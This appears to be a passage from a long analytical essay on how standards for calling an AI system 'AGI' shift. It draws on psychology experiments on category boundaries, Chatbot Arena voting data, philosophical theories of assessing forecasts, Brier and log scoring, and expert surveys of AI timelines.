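A company that sells AI has an interest in announcing AGI, and a modest definition makes this easier. When Jensen Huang accepted Lex Fridman's billion-dollar test in March, R&D World reports, he was thinking of an agent that makes a briefly popular app. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. The consultancy Forrester said in September that Astra met a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier, and it sells its clients the report that explains what to do next. Publishing the definition first counts in Forrester's favour under the first test, but it chose the definition and judged the result itself.

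A company can also profit from saying that AGI doesn't exist yet, since it can raise money to build AGI only until it exists. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders set standards by profitability, and demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries that nobody expects of an individual person. The same firm may thus prefer a lower standard when it talks to customers than when it talks to investors. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suspected that our willingness to call AI intelligent may just reflect business owners' power to move the goalposts on key words.

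Academics have less money at stake, but they do have reputations. A confident "yes" in *Nature* brings far more attention than "it depends on the definition" would. Marcus has the opposite interest, because if he conceded that language models had become AGI, he would give up the position that made him well known. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he described half a trillion dollars of investment as resting on a premise that he had "long argued" was unlikely to succeed. Paying readers also support his newsletter.

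These interests don't show that anyone is wrong or insincere, and experiments would have to test whether they bias judgement. But they do affect whose definition others should adopt. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an interested company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound but still needs an outside check. The proposed audit covers who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify the result and who may revise the definition later. The ten tasks Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage do fairly well on the first two points, because they expected different results and had to agree on the wording before either knew who would be right.

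## Experiments on how people move category boundaries

Someone's earlier writing can show that they changed their standard for AGI, but it seldom shows why. They may have had a motive to change it, or the order in which they encountered AI systems may have affected their judgement without their noticing. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with colours, faces and lists of human traits. Some of the experiments involve AI, but none included a question about where people draw the line for AGI.

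### The order of the colours

Contextualists expect people to switch categories at different points on different runs, as Ana and Ben did with their ten models. Experiments with ordered colours can show whether people tend to switch late or early.

Suppose 100 squares run gradually from green to blue, and you name the colour of each in turn. If you switch to "blue" at square 60 when starting from the green end, but to "green" at square 40 when starting from the blue end, you are keeping the first colour name longer in both directions. This is called hysteresis. If you instead switch at square 40 when starting from green and at square 60 when starting from blue, you are switching early in both directions, which is called enhanced contrast.

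Hysteresis is familiar from work on ambiguous pictures. In *Soritical Series and Fisher Series*, Égré complains that psychologists have collected a lot of empirical evidence about vagueness but philosophers have discussed little of it. The Fisher series is a row of drawings in which a man's face gradually turns into the figure of a woman. People who start with the face tend to keep seeing it in drawings that people who start at the other end see as a woman.

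Raffman looked for order effects in how people use ordinary colour words, and described the experiment in *Unruly Words* (2014). Her later paper *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* reports that speakers showed both hysteresis and enhanced contrast. The colours and lighting stayed the same, and only the order changed. Raffman suggests that without such effects, people could not apply vague words to a smooth series at all.

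Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for hysteresis, the tendency to keep applying a category past its usual boundary, and mainly found the opposite. In two studies, people categorised squares on the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. They switched categories early, both when they chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about a single name. The effect disappeared when people matched colours instead of naming them, so the order of the squares seems to have changed how people used the words more than how the squares looked.

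The two patterns make opposite predictions about AI. The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, people who see only one system, without having followed its predecessors, call it AGI if it scores at least 60 on a scale of ability.

| Pattern | Score at which a long-time follower switches to "AGI" | Where the follower and the newcomer disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 70 | At 65, only the newcomer says "AGI" |
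| Enhanced contrast | 50 | At 55, only the follower says "AGI" |

Hysteresis would help explain why the observer from 1995 is more impressed than we are. But if people judge AI as they judged the squares in the 2013 studies, those who have watched it improve from a clear "not AGI" should be the first to say that AGI has arrived. We therefore can't predict from the colour experiments which way followers of AI will err. The experiments were also short and used a smooth series, whereas people follow AI for years, with long gaps, and learn about it along the way.

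These results partly support the idea of a contextual shift, because people can change their verdict on a borderline case when neither the case nor the meaning of the word has changed. But the truth doesn't necessarily change with the verdict. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, though its temperature is the same for both.

Raffman goes further, arguing that if every use of colour words shows order effects, the colours those words name cannot be physical or otherwise objective. She could answer the example of the bowl by saying that we have thermometers for temperature, while only the practice of competent speakers determines what counts as blue. That answer is less convincing for AGI, because we can test what a system can do without asking anybody what to call it, and the order in which Ana tries the models doesn't change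 what they can do. Neither the tests nor Ana's habit of drawing the line late or early determines exactly where it should go.

### When examples become rare or common

A second group of experiments changed how often people saw examples of a category. In the best known, *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. In one group this share then fell in steps to 6%, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In the other group the share stayed at 50%, and the students' boundary between blue and not blue did not move.

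The researchers ran seven studies, all with students at Harvard.

| Study | People analysed | What changed | What happened to the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rarer | "Blue" widened |
| 2 | 39 | The same, after a warning that they would | "Blue" widened |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with some students told to be consistent and some also offered a bonus for it | "Blue" widened |
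| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rarer gradually or all at once | "Blue" widened |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | "Blue" narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | "Threat" widened |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals became rarer | Students rejected more ambiguous proposals |

In the third study, the five most consistent students were to receive $10 each, but the boundary still moved. People may therefore fail to keep their old standard even when they sincerely try to. This is a reason not to assume bad faith when a sceptic's standard for AGI rises.

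In Study 5, the one that resembles AI, blue dots became more common instead of rarer. Their share rose from 6% to 50%, and students became less likely to call dots in the middle of the range blue. If people treat "intelligent" the same way, they will apply it to fewer middling machines as impressive ones become common. That would produce something like the AI effect even if no one wanted to protect humanity's distinction. But the evidence that people respond this way when examples become more common comes only from 22 students judging dots. In the studies of faces and research proposals, which are closer to judgements of intelligence, the researchers only made examples rarer.

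Levari and colleagues think some of these shifts are proper and others are not. A shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. "Impressive" seems to work like "ripe", because we use it to compare a thing with the available alternatives. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, it works more like "assault", and whether a machine qualifies should not depend on how many other capable machines exist.

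Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain that people searching images for targets miss more of them when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between these results. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When the researchers told them whether each answer was right, rarity made them less willing to call a lesion a target. Without feedback, they shifted slightly the other way, as Levari's students had, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which feedback exaggerated how many targets people had missed, which made them too ready to report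 one.

People who use AI get plenty of feedback about whether its code runs or its arithmetic is right, but nobody can tell them whether they were right to call it intelligent. In making that judgement, they are more like the volunteers who got no feedback, so we should expect the growing number of good machines to narrow their category of "intelligent" at most modestly.

### A million votes on unchanged models

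To find out whether people have become harder to please, we would need to show them the same AI models over a long period without naming them. Chatbot Arena, a public website, did roughly this by accident. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, then votes for one, calls a tie or says both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes on pairs of "frozen" models, which their developers had published as fixed versions. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month; the overall share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in both an early and a late period. Across those fourteen pairs combined, it rose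 from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Meanwhile, the ranking hardly changed. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about as often at the end as at the start. Voters still agreed about which answer was better, but they more often judged neither good enough.

The mix of voters or their questions may have changed over time, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared each voter's earlier and later votes, using an identifier based on the voter's network address. Among 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It was 0.97 points for dated model versions whose answers also stayed about the same length, a sign that nobody had altered how they ran. The part of the rise that comes from the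 voters may therefore be smaller than the headline figure, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The researchers describe a vote with a simple model. If *a* and *b* are the two answers, *q* is the quality a voter sees in an answer and *r* is the quality the voter requires, then the voter rejects both when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

Suppose a voter scores two answers 6 and 5 out of ten, accepts only answers that score at least 5.5, and so picks the better one. A year later, the voter requires a 7 and rejects both. Another voter still requires 5.5 but has learned to check references, finds an invented one in each answer, lowers their scores to 5 and 4, and so also rejects both.

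Chen, Zheng and Zhu call both of these voters pickier, which suits their purpose because a company would see its ratings fall in either case. The difference matters for the dispute about moving goalposts, because only the voter who now requires 7 has changed standard, while the one who checks references has discovered something about the answers. It is hard to tell from the votes which of these happened. In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers, which is consistent with practice helping people spot flaws. But after the researchers took the number of earlier votes into account, the same voters still became harsher by 1.50 points a month. They could have learned to spot flaws elsewhere, or their expectations could have risen.

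People did not become harsher on the next vote after seeing one strong model. Their harshness changed slowly, and toward nearly all the models at once. When the researchers estimated each month's harshness from other models and subtracted it, a model's average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Models across the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

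This is the closest thing to a test of the mirror case with AI, and the result is what the results with dots would lead us to expect. However, voters judged the quality of answers, not the intelligence of the models. Someone could reject two mediocre wedding speeches and still think the models that wrote them are more intelligent than any before. The votes also end in August 2024, so they can't show how people have reacted to the much better models since.

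Voters on Chatbot Arena wrote their own prompts, so even someone who saw the same pair of models twice was usually reading new answers. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) had people rate the same text twice. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one written by a human. Typically about three weeks later, they rated the human idea again alongside another six AI-generated ideas. Nobody had told them they would see it again. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is small enough to be due to chance.

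Despite the paper's title, the researchers as a group did not clearly become stricter or more lenient. Individuals were inconsistent, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change was more than noise. Three weeks is too short to detect a drift as slow as the one on Chatbot Arena. But the result suggests that if a single critic gives a model 8 in March and 6 in April, the drop may be noise rather than a sign of a new standard or new evidence.

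### Articles about AI and trees

None of these experiments tested whether people move a boundary because they dislike how it classifies them. The social psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began to wonder about this when the program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they noticed that people who discussed the news often sounded defensive and turned to what the program couldn't do. Psychologists have long held that people define their own group by contrast with other groups. If AI had become such a group, people might change their idea of what makes us human to stay distinct from it.

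Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that most saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the rest.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half about an "artificial intelligence revolution" and half about the remarkable abilities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. In another experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving was enough to raise these ratings. The project, published in 2023, included five studies with 5,111 participants in all.

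Santoro and Monin called their result the "AI Effect", but it differs from the AI effect that McCorduck and Tesler described, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Santoro and Monin expected something similar, that people who read about AI would rate logic and language as less essential to being human. Instead, their participants rated love and humour as more essential and did not lower their ratings of logic and language. The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, not to intelligence, so someone could give love more weight and still agree that a machine without it is AGI.

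Because participants were randomly assigned an article, the experiments show that reading about AI caused the change. They provide weaker evidence about the motive. Someone who has just read about Sweden might describe Norway by its fjords without feeling threatened by Sweden. Similarly, an article about AI may just draw attention to how people differ from machines. In that case, the comparison changed, as it does when we move from the tailor to the basketball coach, and nobody revised anything to avoid an unwelcome result. To show that the motive is defensive, an experimenter would have to vary how threatened people feel while keeping the comparison the same.

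People don't always respond to humanlike machines by setting themselves apart. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who saw humanlike minds in machines with social and emotional abilities came to see human employees as less human, because they began to think of people as more like machines. When the machines had abilities that no human could have, they contrasted people with machines instead. If that holds more widely, whether people react defensively depends on what kind of machine they have in mind.

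Santoro and Monin, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made such systems familiar. They ask whether people who now use AI every day still feel threatened by its progress or have got used to it.

Motives could also make people more willing to call machines intelligent. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed researchers and found that those who said their goal was to create intelligent systems were more likely to call current systems intelligent. Their interests may have coloured their judgement, but people who already think machines can be intelligent may also be more likely to try to build one, and we can't separate these explanations with a single survey.

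### Judgements of machines from year to year

Two other studies found that people's opinion of machines went up as the machines improved. If the AI effect were strong, their opinion should have stayed roughly level, as the share of rejected answers did on Chatbot Arena.

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers rated philosophical texts by humans and by AI over three years. In 2023 they gave the human texts significantly higher scores. By 2024 the scores were nearly equal, and in 2025 the AI texts scored higher, for example 4.5 to 4.1 for accuracy. The AI texts scored higher even for originality, which a defensive philosopher might have been expected to reserve for humans.

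The texts changed from year to year, so the philosophers may have become stricter while the writing improved even faster. But they also rated human texts, and a stricter standard would have lowered both sets of scores, leaving the comparison much the same. Similarly, voters' absolute verdicts on Chatbot Arena drifted while their rankings stayed stable. Comparing a machine with something that has stayed the same is a more reliable way for people to check whether their standards have shifted than asking whether the machine is good enough.

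The general public also seems to have warmed to AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected 12,000 metaphors for AI from nationally representative samples of Americans, month by month, and found that people increasingly saw it as humanlike and warm. This is hard to reconcile with a simple AI effect, and closer to Turing's prediction that people would come to speak of machines thinking. However, the study asked different people each month, so it could not track how any individual's view changed. Someone can also find a chatbot warm without thinking it intelligent.

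## What a moving standard does to a forecast

If people's standards drift without their noticing, they may judge an old forecast by a standard the forecaster never used. Sometimes the forecaster gives no standard at all. Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, publishes an annual State of AI Report that makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the October 2026 edition rated two of the ten earlier predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, on the principle that a prediction with several conditions should be graded on all of them, not just the easiest. The last of the nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee asks how anyone will grade it a year from now, since Benaich gave no definition and therefore no conditions to check.

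### What a forecast rules out

When we test a forecast, we can treat its content as the outcomes it rules out. "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow" rules out a dry day. "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow or it won't" rules out nothing, so it can't fail, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecast also has to leave some outcomes open. "It will rain all day and stay dry all day" rules out every outcome, so it can't come true.

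For a forecast of AGI by 2030, the outcomes are the levels that the best AI system might have reached by then. Suppose that system could turn out like any of Ana's ten models, where Models 4 to 7 were the borderline cases. The forecast rules out four outcomes if the line for AGI lies just below Model 5, and seven if the line lies just below Model 8. The higher line makes the forecast bolder and more likely to fail. Until we know where the line is, we can't tell whether a system like Model 6 would count for or against the forecast.

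Forecasters often give a probability instead of a yes or no. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance doesn't strictly rule anything out, but accepts a small penalty if AGI arrives and a large one if it doesn't. The standard for AGI still determines which outcomes bring the large penalty.

### Whose standard?

Suppose that in 2020 Nora says, "We will have AGI by 2030." She could mean that some system will meet the standard she and her listeners use in 2020, or the standard people will use in 2030. It is also possible that the right standard is the one used by whoever judges the forecast, so a historian in 2050 should apply the standard of 2050.

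We understand ordinary predictions in all three ways. If a doctor says in January, "Your blood pressure will be normal by June," and a medical association raises the official limit in May, the new limit doesn't make the prediction true, because the doctor meant January's standard. But "This laptop will be slow by 2030" is about the standard of 2030, since the laptop itself will run as fast as it does now. And if someone predicted in 1960 that the new town hall would be beautiful, we tend to judge the prediction by our own taste.

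Indexical and non-indexical contextualism both naturally lead to the first reading, so the three readings don't correspond one-to-one to these two views and relativism. On the indexical version, Nora's context fixed the content of "AGI", so her forecast was and still is that some system will meet the 2020 standard.

*Nonindexical contextualism* (MacFarlane 2009) distinguishes the non-indexical version from the indexical one. On the non-indexical version, the content is the same in 2020 and 2030, but we still judge an assertion by the standard of the context in which the speaker made it, so the 2020 standard applies to Nora's here too. Suppose a sceptic in 2030 says, "Nora predicted AGI, and there isn't any." On the indexical version, the sceptic is denying a different claim from the one Nora made. The non-indexical version implies, awkwardly, that the sceptic correctly denies what Nora said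 even though Nora made no mistake in saying it.

A non-indexical contextualist can get the second reading by also assuming that being AGI depends on people's interests at the time, as it would on Fara's theory. We check "The shop will be open at noon" by looking at the shop at noon. Similarly, we would check Nora's forecast by looking at both the machines and the interests of 2030. This would make "AGI" work like "slow". But the future tense could also have us assess the machines of 2030 by the standard in force when Nora made her forecast, as it does with blood pressure, so the grammar of the sentence doesn't settle which reading is right.

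### Relativism about the future

The third reading is relativism, in the sense that MacFarlane gave the word. *Relativism* (2011), a survey article on his website, explains it with the example of Joe, who loves Vegemite and says that his sandwich is tasty. Contextualists judge Joe's remark by Joe's taste. For a relativist, the taste of whoever is assessing the remark is what counts, so it is accurate as assessed by Joe and inaccurate as assessed by Sasha, who can't stand Vegemite. If we put standards for AGI in place of tastes, the two rules are:

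- Contextualism: a forecast is accurate if it is true given the facts and the forecaster's standard.
- Relativism: a forecast is accurate, as assessed by a particular judge, if it is true given the facts and that judge's standard.

If Joe comes to hate Vegemite, relativism implies that he should regard his earlier opinion of it as wrong. Likewise, if Nora's standard has risen by 2030, she should take back her forecast, even if the machines turned out exactly as she expected. If her standard fell again by 2040, she might have to reinstate it. A relativist can therefore score a forecast on any given day, but the score always remains open to revision.

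MacFarlane also defends relativism about predictions in general, for a different reason. Themistocles says, "There will be a sea battle tomorrow," when nothing determines whether there will be one. *Future Contingents and Relative Truth* describes a conflict between two compelling thoughts about such predictions. It seems arbitrary to call the prediction true or false while both futures are open, but once the battle is raging, we can hardly deny that Themistocles was right. MacFarlane accepts both thoughts by making the prediction's accuracy depend on when somebody assesses it. Besson and Hattiangadi (2019) reply in *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation* that the theory refutes itself even if we grant all its assumptions.

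Whoever is right about that, a forecast of the sea battle can be scored without trouble. Assessors disagree only because some live before the battle and some after, and everyone who lives after it gives the same verdict. With AGI, people in 2030, 2040 and 2050 could know everything about the systems of 2030 and still give different verdicts because their standards differ. One can therefore accept MacFarlane's account of the sea battle without letting each generation judge Nora by its own standard.

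The first reading seems the best default, because forecasts are for people who have to act before the event. Nora's listeners made their plans in 2020 and could only interpret her forecast by the standard of that year. If she meant a later standard, she should have told them.

But if vagueness is indecision, as MacFarlane holds, Nora may not have had a definite standard for AGI in 2020. In that case her forecast fails if the best system of 2030 is like Models 1 to 3 and succeeds if it is like Models 8 to 10. If the system falls in between, the honest course is to leave the forecast unscored or publish both scores.

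### One forecast, two scores

Suppose now that Nora gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2030, and that the best system of 2030 meets the standard of 2020 but not that of 2030. A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. By the standard of 2020, AGI has arrived and Nora scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is very good. By the standard of 2030, it hasn't, and she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which is much worse than the 0.25 she would have got for saying 50%.

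The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Nora's penalty is 0.32 bits under the 2020 standard and 2.32 bits under the 2030 standard. The penalties differ by two bits because she thought AGI four times as likely as no AGI, and log₂ 4 = 2.

Two of her colleagues made forecasts as well. Petra said 50% and Omar said 10%.

| Forecaster | Probability of AGI | Brier score, 2020 standard | Brier score, 2030 standard | Score if the forecaster chooses |
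|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Petra | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Omar | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If forecasters can choose the standard afterwards, Nora will point to what people meant in 2020 and Omar to what everyone means now. Both get excellent scores even though they disagreed completely, and Petra, who admitted that she didn't know, comes last. A forecaster who gave a probability of p gets the smaller of p² and (1 − p)², which is never more than 0.25, and lower scores are better. The scoring rule therefore no longer penalizes overconfidence, and more extreme forecasts get better scores.

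A hostile critic can use the same freedom against them, judging Nora by the 2030 standard and Omar by the 2020 one, so that both look worse than someone who has never thought about AI. None of these people has to be dishonest. Nora may sincerely remember what she meant, and Omar may sincerely believe he had the stricter standard in mind all along.

The choice of standard matters only if the best system meets one standard but not the other. Omar's forecast would be wrong under either standard if the system met both, as would Nora's if it met neither.

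### Standards that settle the answer in advance

Some standards make forecasts uninformative. If AGI meant whatever machines can't yet do, as in Tesler's saying, then "AGI by year *t*" would be false for every *t*, because any skill a machine learned would drop out of the definition. A forecaster could give AGI a 0% chance every year and always get a perfect score, whether AI stagnated or cured every disease, so we couldn't use that score to judge what the forecaster knows.

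A standard can also fall to meet the latest product. If a company calls whatever it has just released AGI, then "AGI by 2030" comes true as soon as the company releases anything. A forecaster who always says 100% then gets a perfect score with just as little skill.

Most real standards probably move less than this, but they can still make a forecast wrong. Suppose the best system scores 60 on some scale of ability in 2020 and gains 5 points a year. If AGI always requires 100 points, it arrives in 2028. If the requirement rises by 2 points a year, the gap of 40 points closes by only 3 points a year, and AGI arrives in 2033. If the requirement rises by 5 points a year, AGI is always 40 points away. A forecaster who predicted the system's scores correctly but assumed a fixed requirement would be five years too early in the second case, and in the third would predict an arrival that never happens.

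*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes studies of old predictions which found, from limited data, that people tended to expect AGI in about 15 to 25 years, no matter when they were asked. A standard that rose as fast as machines improved would produce this pattern, but so would forecasters who were always too optimistic or who picked a date far enough away to be safe. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these happened.

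### A standard that moves by a rule

A moving standard does no harm if people know in advance how it will move. A government that promises a minimum wage of two-thirds of the median wage in 2030 doesn't know how much that will be, but voters will be able to check whether it kept the promise.

In the same way, Nora could predict that by 2030 an AI system will do accounts better than a typical 2030 accountant using that year's software. Her forecast depends on how much both AI and accountants improve. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that a system will outperform a 2020 accountant and, if one does, a 50% chance that it will also outperform a 2030 accountant. Her forecast should then be 40%. If it fails, we can compare the system with a 2020 accountant to see whether she overestimated AI or underestimated accountants.

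Other people must be able to apply a forecast's rule for what counts as AGI without asking the forecaster. Chollet's rule, that AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, partly meets this requirement. "The standard will rise as we learn more" doesn't, because it leaves open how far the standard will rise and who decides.

A forecasting question can also let a named person decide whether AGI exists. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it does. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the tournament's superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, gave a median probability of 20.5% that he would do so by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%, even though the deadline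 was twenty years later. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such a substitute would.

Only about 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom and 78 answered the survey, so the two groups weren't identical. But ChatGPT came out between the tournament and the end of the survey, which should have made people expect AGI sooner. Perhaps the superforecasters thought Bostrom would accept something less than a full substitute for human labour. They also seem to have been unsure of their own views. About 26% put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, yet about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within the next 50 years.

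The probability that a judge will declare something is also not the probability that it will have happened. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, illustrates this with an expert who puts the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 23%. The expert also thinks that a panel will say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then:

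(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

The survey that titotal was criticising, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), had actually asked a third question, what *share* of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the first version of the survey's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. The researchers corrected the text but defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but titotal would also ask the experts directly what they believe, and score only their forecasts of the panel's vote.

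LEAP used a panel to judge AGI as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which the organisers asked whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the human standard stays fixed, but the panellists' judgement of whether a system meets it may change over time.

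The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 and, *if* that happened, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the overall chance of a majority by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", a higher standard than beating nine professionals out of ten.

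### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

The best-known example of how much wording matters comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of the researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation. (These years are often called medians, but they come from averaging the researchers' probability curves, not from ranking their answers.)

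Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Similar gaps had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The assumption that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation harder to believe in. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have estimated when firms *would* automate them,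 although the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Readers make the same substitutions. Sarma and colleagues say the date for occupations requires economic deployment, which the question excluded. At one point they also say the question about tasks was when machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an earlier survey and sets a much lower standard. Either change would make the gap between the two dates look less puzzling than it is.

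The wording of a question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked the other half for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Differences between surveys are therefore weak evidence that researchers' standards have changed, unless the questions had the same form.

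Different wordings can also conceal agreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will exist and the second when it will change the economy. With electricity, factories took decades to get from one to the other. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

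### What survives a shifting label

Forecasters can name a specific capability instead of using the word "AGI". In 2023 the researchers in Grace's survey gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

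AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so we can already score these answers, although people still disagree about whether AGI exists. The Brier score is 0.16 for the median expert, 0.04 for someone who said 81% and 0.49 for someone who said 30%. A single event can't show who forecasts better, but nobody can improve their score by redefining intelligence. The spread of answers also shows that experts can disagree widely even about the same fairly precise question, so definitions don't explain all disagreement about the future of AI.

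Named capabilities can be vague too. If a mathematician had solved the problem after an AI system suggested one useful lemma, the experts would have had to argue about what "substantially" meant. But that argument would concern a narrow range of cases, whereas people who argue about AGI may disagree about which abilities count.

With enough forecasts of this kind, we can compare groups of forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked various predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Todd also included his own forecasts for the end of 2026, which were too low.

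Forecasts can also still be compared over time if the standard stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Even if none of these four dates is reliable, researchers came to expect AI sooner under both wordings. The comparison is imperfect because people who had just started using ChatGPT may have understood "every task" differently from those who answered a year earlier. Questions about specific tasks are less open to reinterpretation. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, though most of those dates were less than ten years away to begin with.

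A forecaster can also keep a milestone fixed while changing the evidence they require for it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because the length of tasks AI systems could complete was growing faster than he had thought, and partly because he had lowered a requirement. He had expected an Automated Coder to need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year after seeing how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was.

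Only the task length used as a proxy changed, and the milestone itself stayed the same, although on its own the change might look like moving the goalposts to suit the latest model. Kokotajlo published both figures, so readers can estimate how much the change mattered. Going from one-year tasks to three-year tasks takes about 1.6 doublings, and he thought each doubling took four months, so on a steady trend the lower requirement accounts for roughly six months of the shift.

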